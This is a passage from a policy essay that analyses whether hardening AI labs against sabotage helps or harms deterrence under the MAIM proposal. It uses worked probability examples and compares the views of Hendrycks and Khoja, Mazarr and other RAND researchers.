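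But under MAIM, states could keep developing AI as long as they stopped short of an intelligence recursion. With *V* at 100 and *R* at 50, racing is no longer worthwhile once *s* exceeds 0.5. The objection is therefore much weaker when the threat leaves states with a valuable AI program. It becomes strong again if leaders think anything short of superintelligence is worth little by comparison.

Hardening makes deterrence more difficult by lowering *s*, the chance that sabotage succeeds. If security cut *s* from 0.6 to 0.1, racing would be worth 90, and holding back would still be worth 50. To deter the state, rivals would have to threaten extra damage of more than 400, which is more than four times the value of winning. Wrecking a few data centers wouldn't be enough, so they would have to threaten damage unrelated to AI. MAIM would then rely mainly on punishment, as nuclear deterrence does.

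Mazarr repeats other parts of the critique in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that the threat would fail against a country that reached superintelligence before the attack, because that country could prevent it. His point about hundreds of targets is strong if AI development spreads widely, but weaker while a frontier project depends on a few very large data centers, because an attacker would need to hit only those.

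Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to race. To protect itself, the state would have to divert money and effort from research to hardening. If it did so while rejecting demands for transparency and negotiation, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could justifiably consider more serious steps.

Extensive hardening would probably slow a project down, but cheap fixes like the one Harris and Harris describe wouldn't delay research. AI may also make labs harder to sabotage, even if the labs make no deliberate effort to harden themselves. thezvi expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and the error-checking.

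A slower race is not necessarily safer. Sarah Kreps argues in her volume with colleagues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do. Hardening could prolong that period by both slowing progress and hiding it.

### What hardening reveals

A state preparing to seek dominance would want secure labs, but so would almost any state with valuable AI models. The more common hardening is among states with no such plans, the less a rival can learn from it.

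Suppose that a rival initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state is preparing a bid for dominance. A state that is preparing one hardens its labs 90 percent of the time. If other states do so 60 percent of the time, the chance that a state with hardened labs is preparing a bid is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

The rival's suspicion should rise only slightly, from 10 to 14 percent. The next table compares this with buried data centers, again using invented figures.

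| What the rival observes | Share of other states that do it | Chance of a bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong protection against theft | 60% | 14% |
| A buried data center, when few people expect attacks | 5% | 67% |
| A buried data center, when data centers are common targets in war | 30% | 25% |

Burying a data center is better evidence of hostile intent than protecting model weights, because fewer people have an innocent reason to do it. The Iranian drone strikes in the Gulf could change that, since a government might now bury a data center to protect it from a country other than the rival judging its intent.

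A lab that hardens only against thieves shows little about its government's plans. It might limit how fast data can leave, restrict access to the weights and search employees for hard drives, while leaving its power supply exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that they were discussing states that harden specifically against sabotage. But a rival often won't be able to tell the difference, since staff vetting and isolated networks protect against both theft and sabotage. A focus on theft also doesn't prove that a state is harmless, because a state that wanted a monopoly would have an especially strong reason to stop others from copying its models.

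Hardening is even more difficult to interpret in the scenario Hendrycks and Khoja describe, where a state has already suffered a series of escalating attacks meant to warn it off. Almost any government would improve its defences after such attacks, whether or not it had been planning to dominate anyone. If the attackers treat those defences as confirmation of hostile intent, they will have caused the behaviour they take as evidence. Refusing inspections would reveal more about a state's intent, but a state under attack also has an ordinary reason to keep its attacker's inspectors out.

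What a rival can infer from a lab's hardening depends on who decided to do it. In the United States, private companies decide most of their own security. If one of them moves its models to an isolated network, Chinese analysts may learn something about the company's fear of theft but very little about the president's plans. A sudden government order for every frontier lab to do the same would reveal more.

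### RAND's case for resilience

Several RAND researchers want the United States to harden its AI industry because they think this would make war less likely. Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also avoid falling decisively behind, and would disperse, conceal, harden and actively defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could disable it in a first strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, along with building defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

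Both proposals draw on the Cold War, as MAIM does, but take a different lesson from it. Mazarr says MAIM gets the logic of mutual assured destruction backwards. In his view, peace depended on each side protecting enough of its nuclear forces to retaliate, so that neither could win by striking first. MAIM would instead make the ability to strike first a permanent policy.

Many Cold War strategists thought that protecting missiles and submarines was stabilising, because it ensured retaliation, but that protecting cities was destabilising, because a country with safe cities might dare to attack. An AI project doesn't fit neatly into either category. If the United States can already retaliate with its nuclear forces, it doesn't need secure AI labs to do so. If the labs are building something that could disarm China, protecting them is more like protecting a factory for first-strike weapons.

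In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Mueller observes that most measures to protect AI infrastructure add little to a country's offensive power, so they should frighten rivals less than new weapons would. This is true of a fence or a spare transformer, but such protections reassure a rival only if it isn't already afraid of what the lab will produce.

Mazarr expects little such fear, because he thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. No single advance would give one country complete dominance, and many benefits would take years to become useful. He says most reports suggest that Chinese officials also expect gradual competition, not a sudden strategic defeat. In the worked example, *q* would then stay low even after the thefts stop, and hardening would prevent attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to give one country a huge lead, so *q* is high and a hardened lab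 becomes much more dangerous to its rivals. Much of the disagreement about hardening comes from different expectations of how suddenly AI will advance.

Mazarr accepts that leaders might act differently if a clear threshold appeared and one side feared strategic defeat. By then, the hardening he recommends would have left that side with fewer options short of open attack. He also proposes that the United States learn as much as possible about China's AI programs while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, each government would know less about the other when it most needed reassurance.

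Mueller acknowledges that "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He looks for measures that avoid this choice, and his clearest example is getting better at identifying who carried out a covert attack. A saboteur would then have more reason to fear retaliation, even if the victim's labs were no harder to enter.
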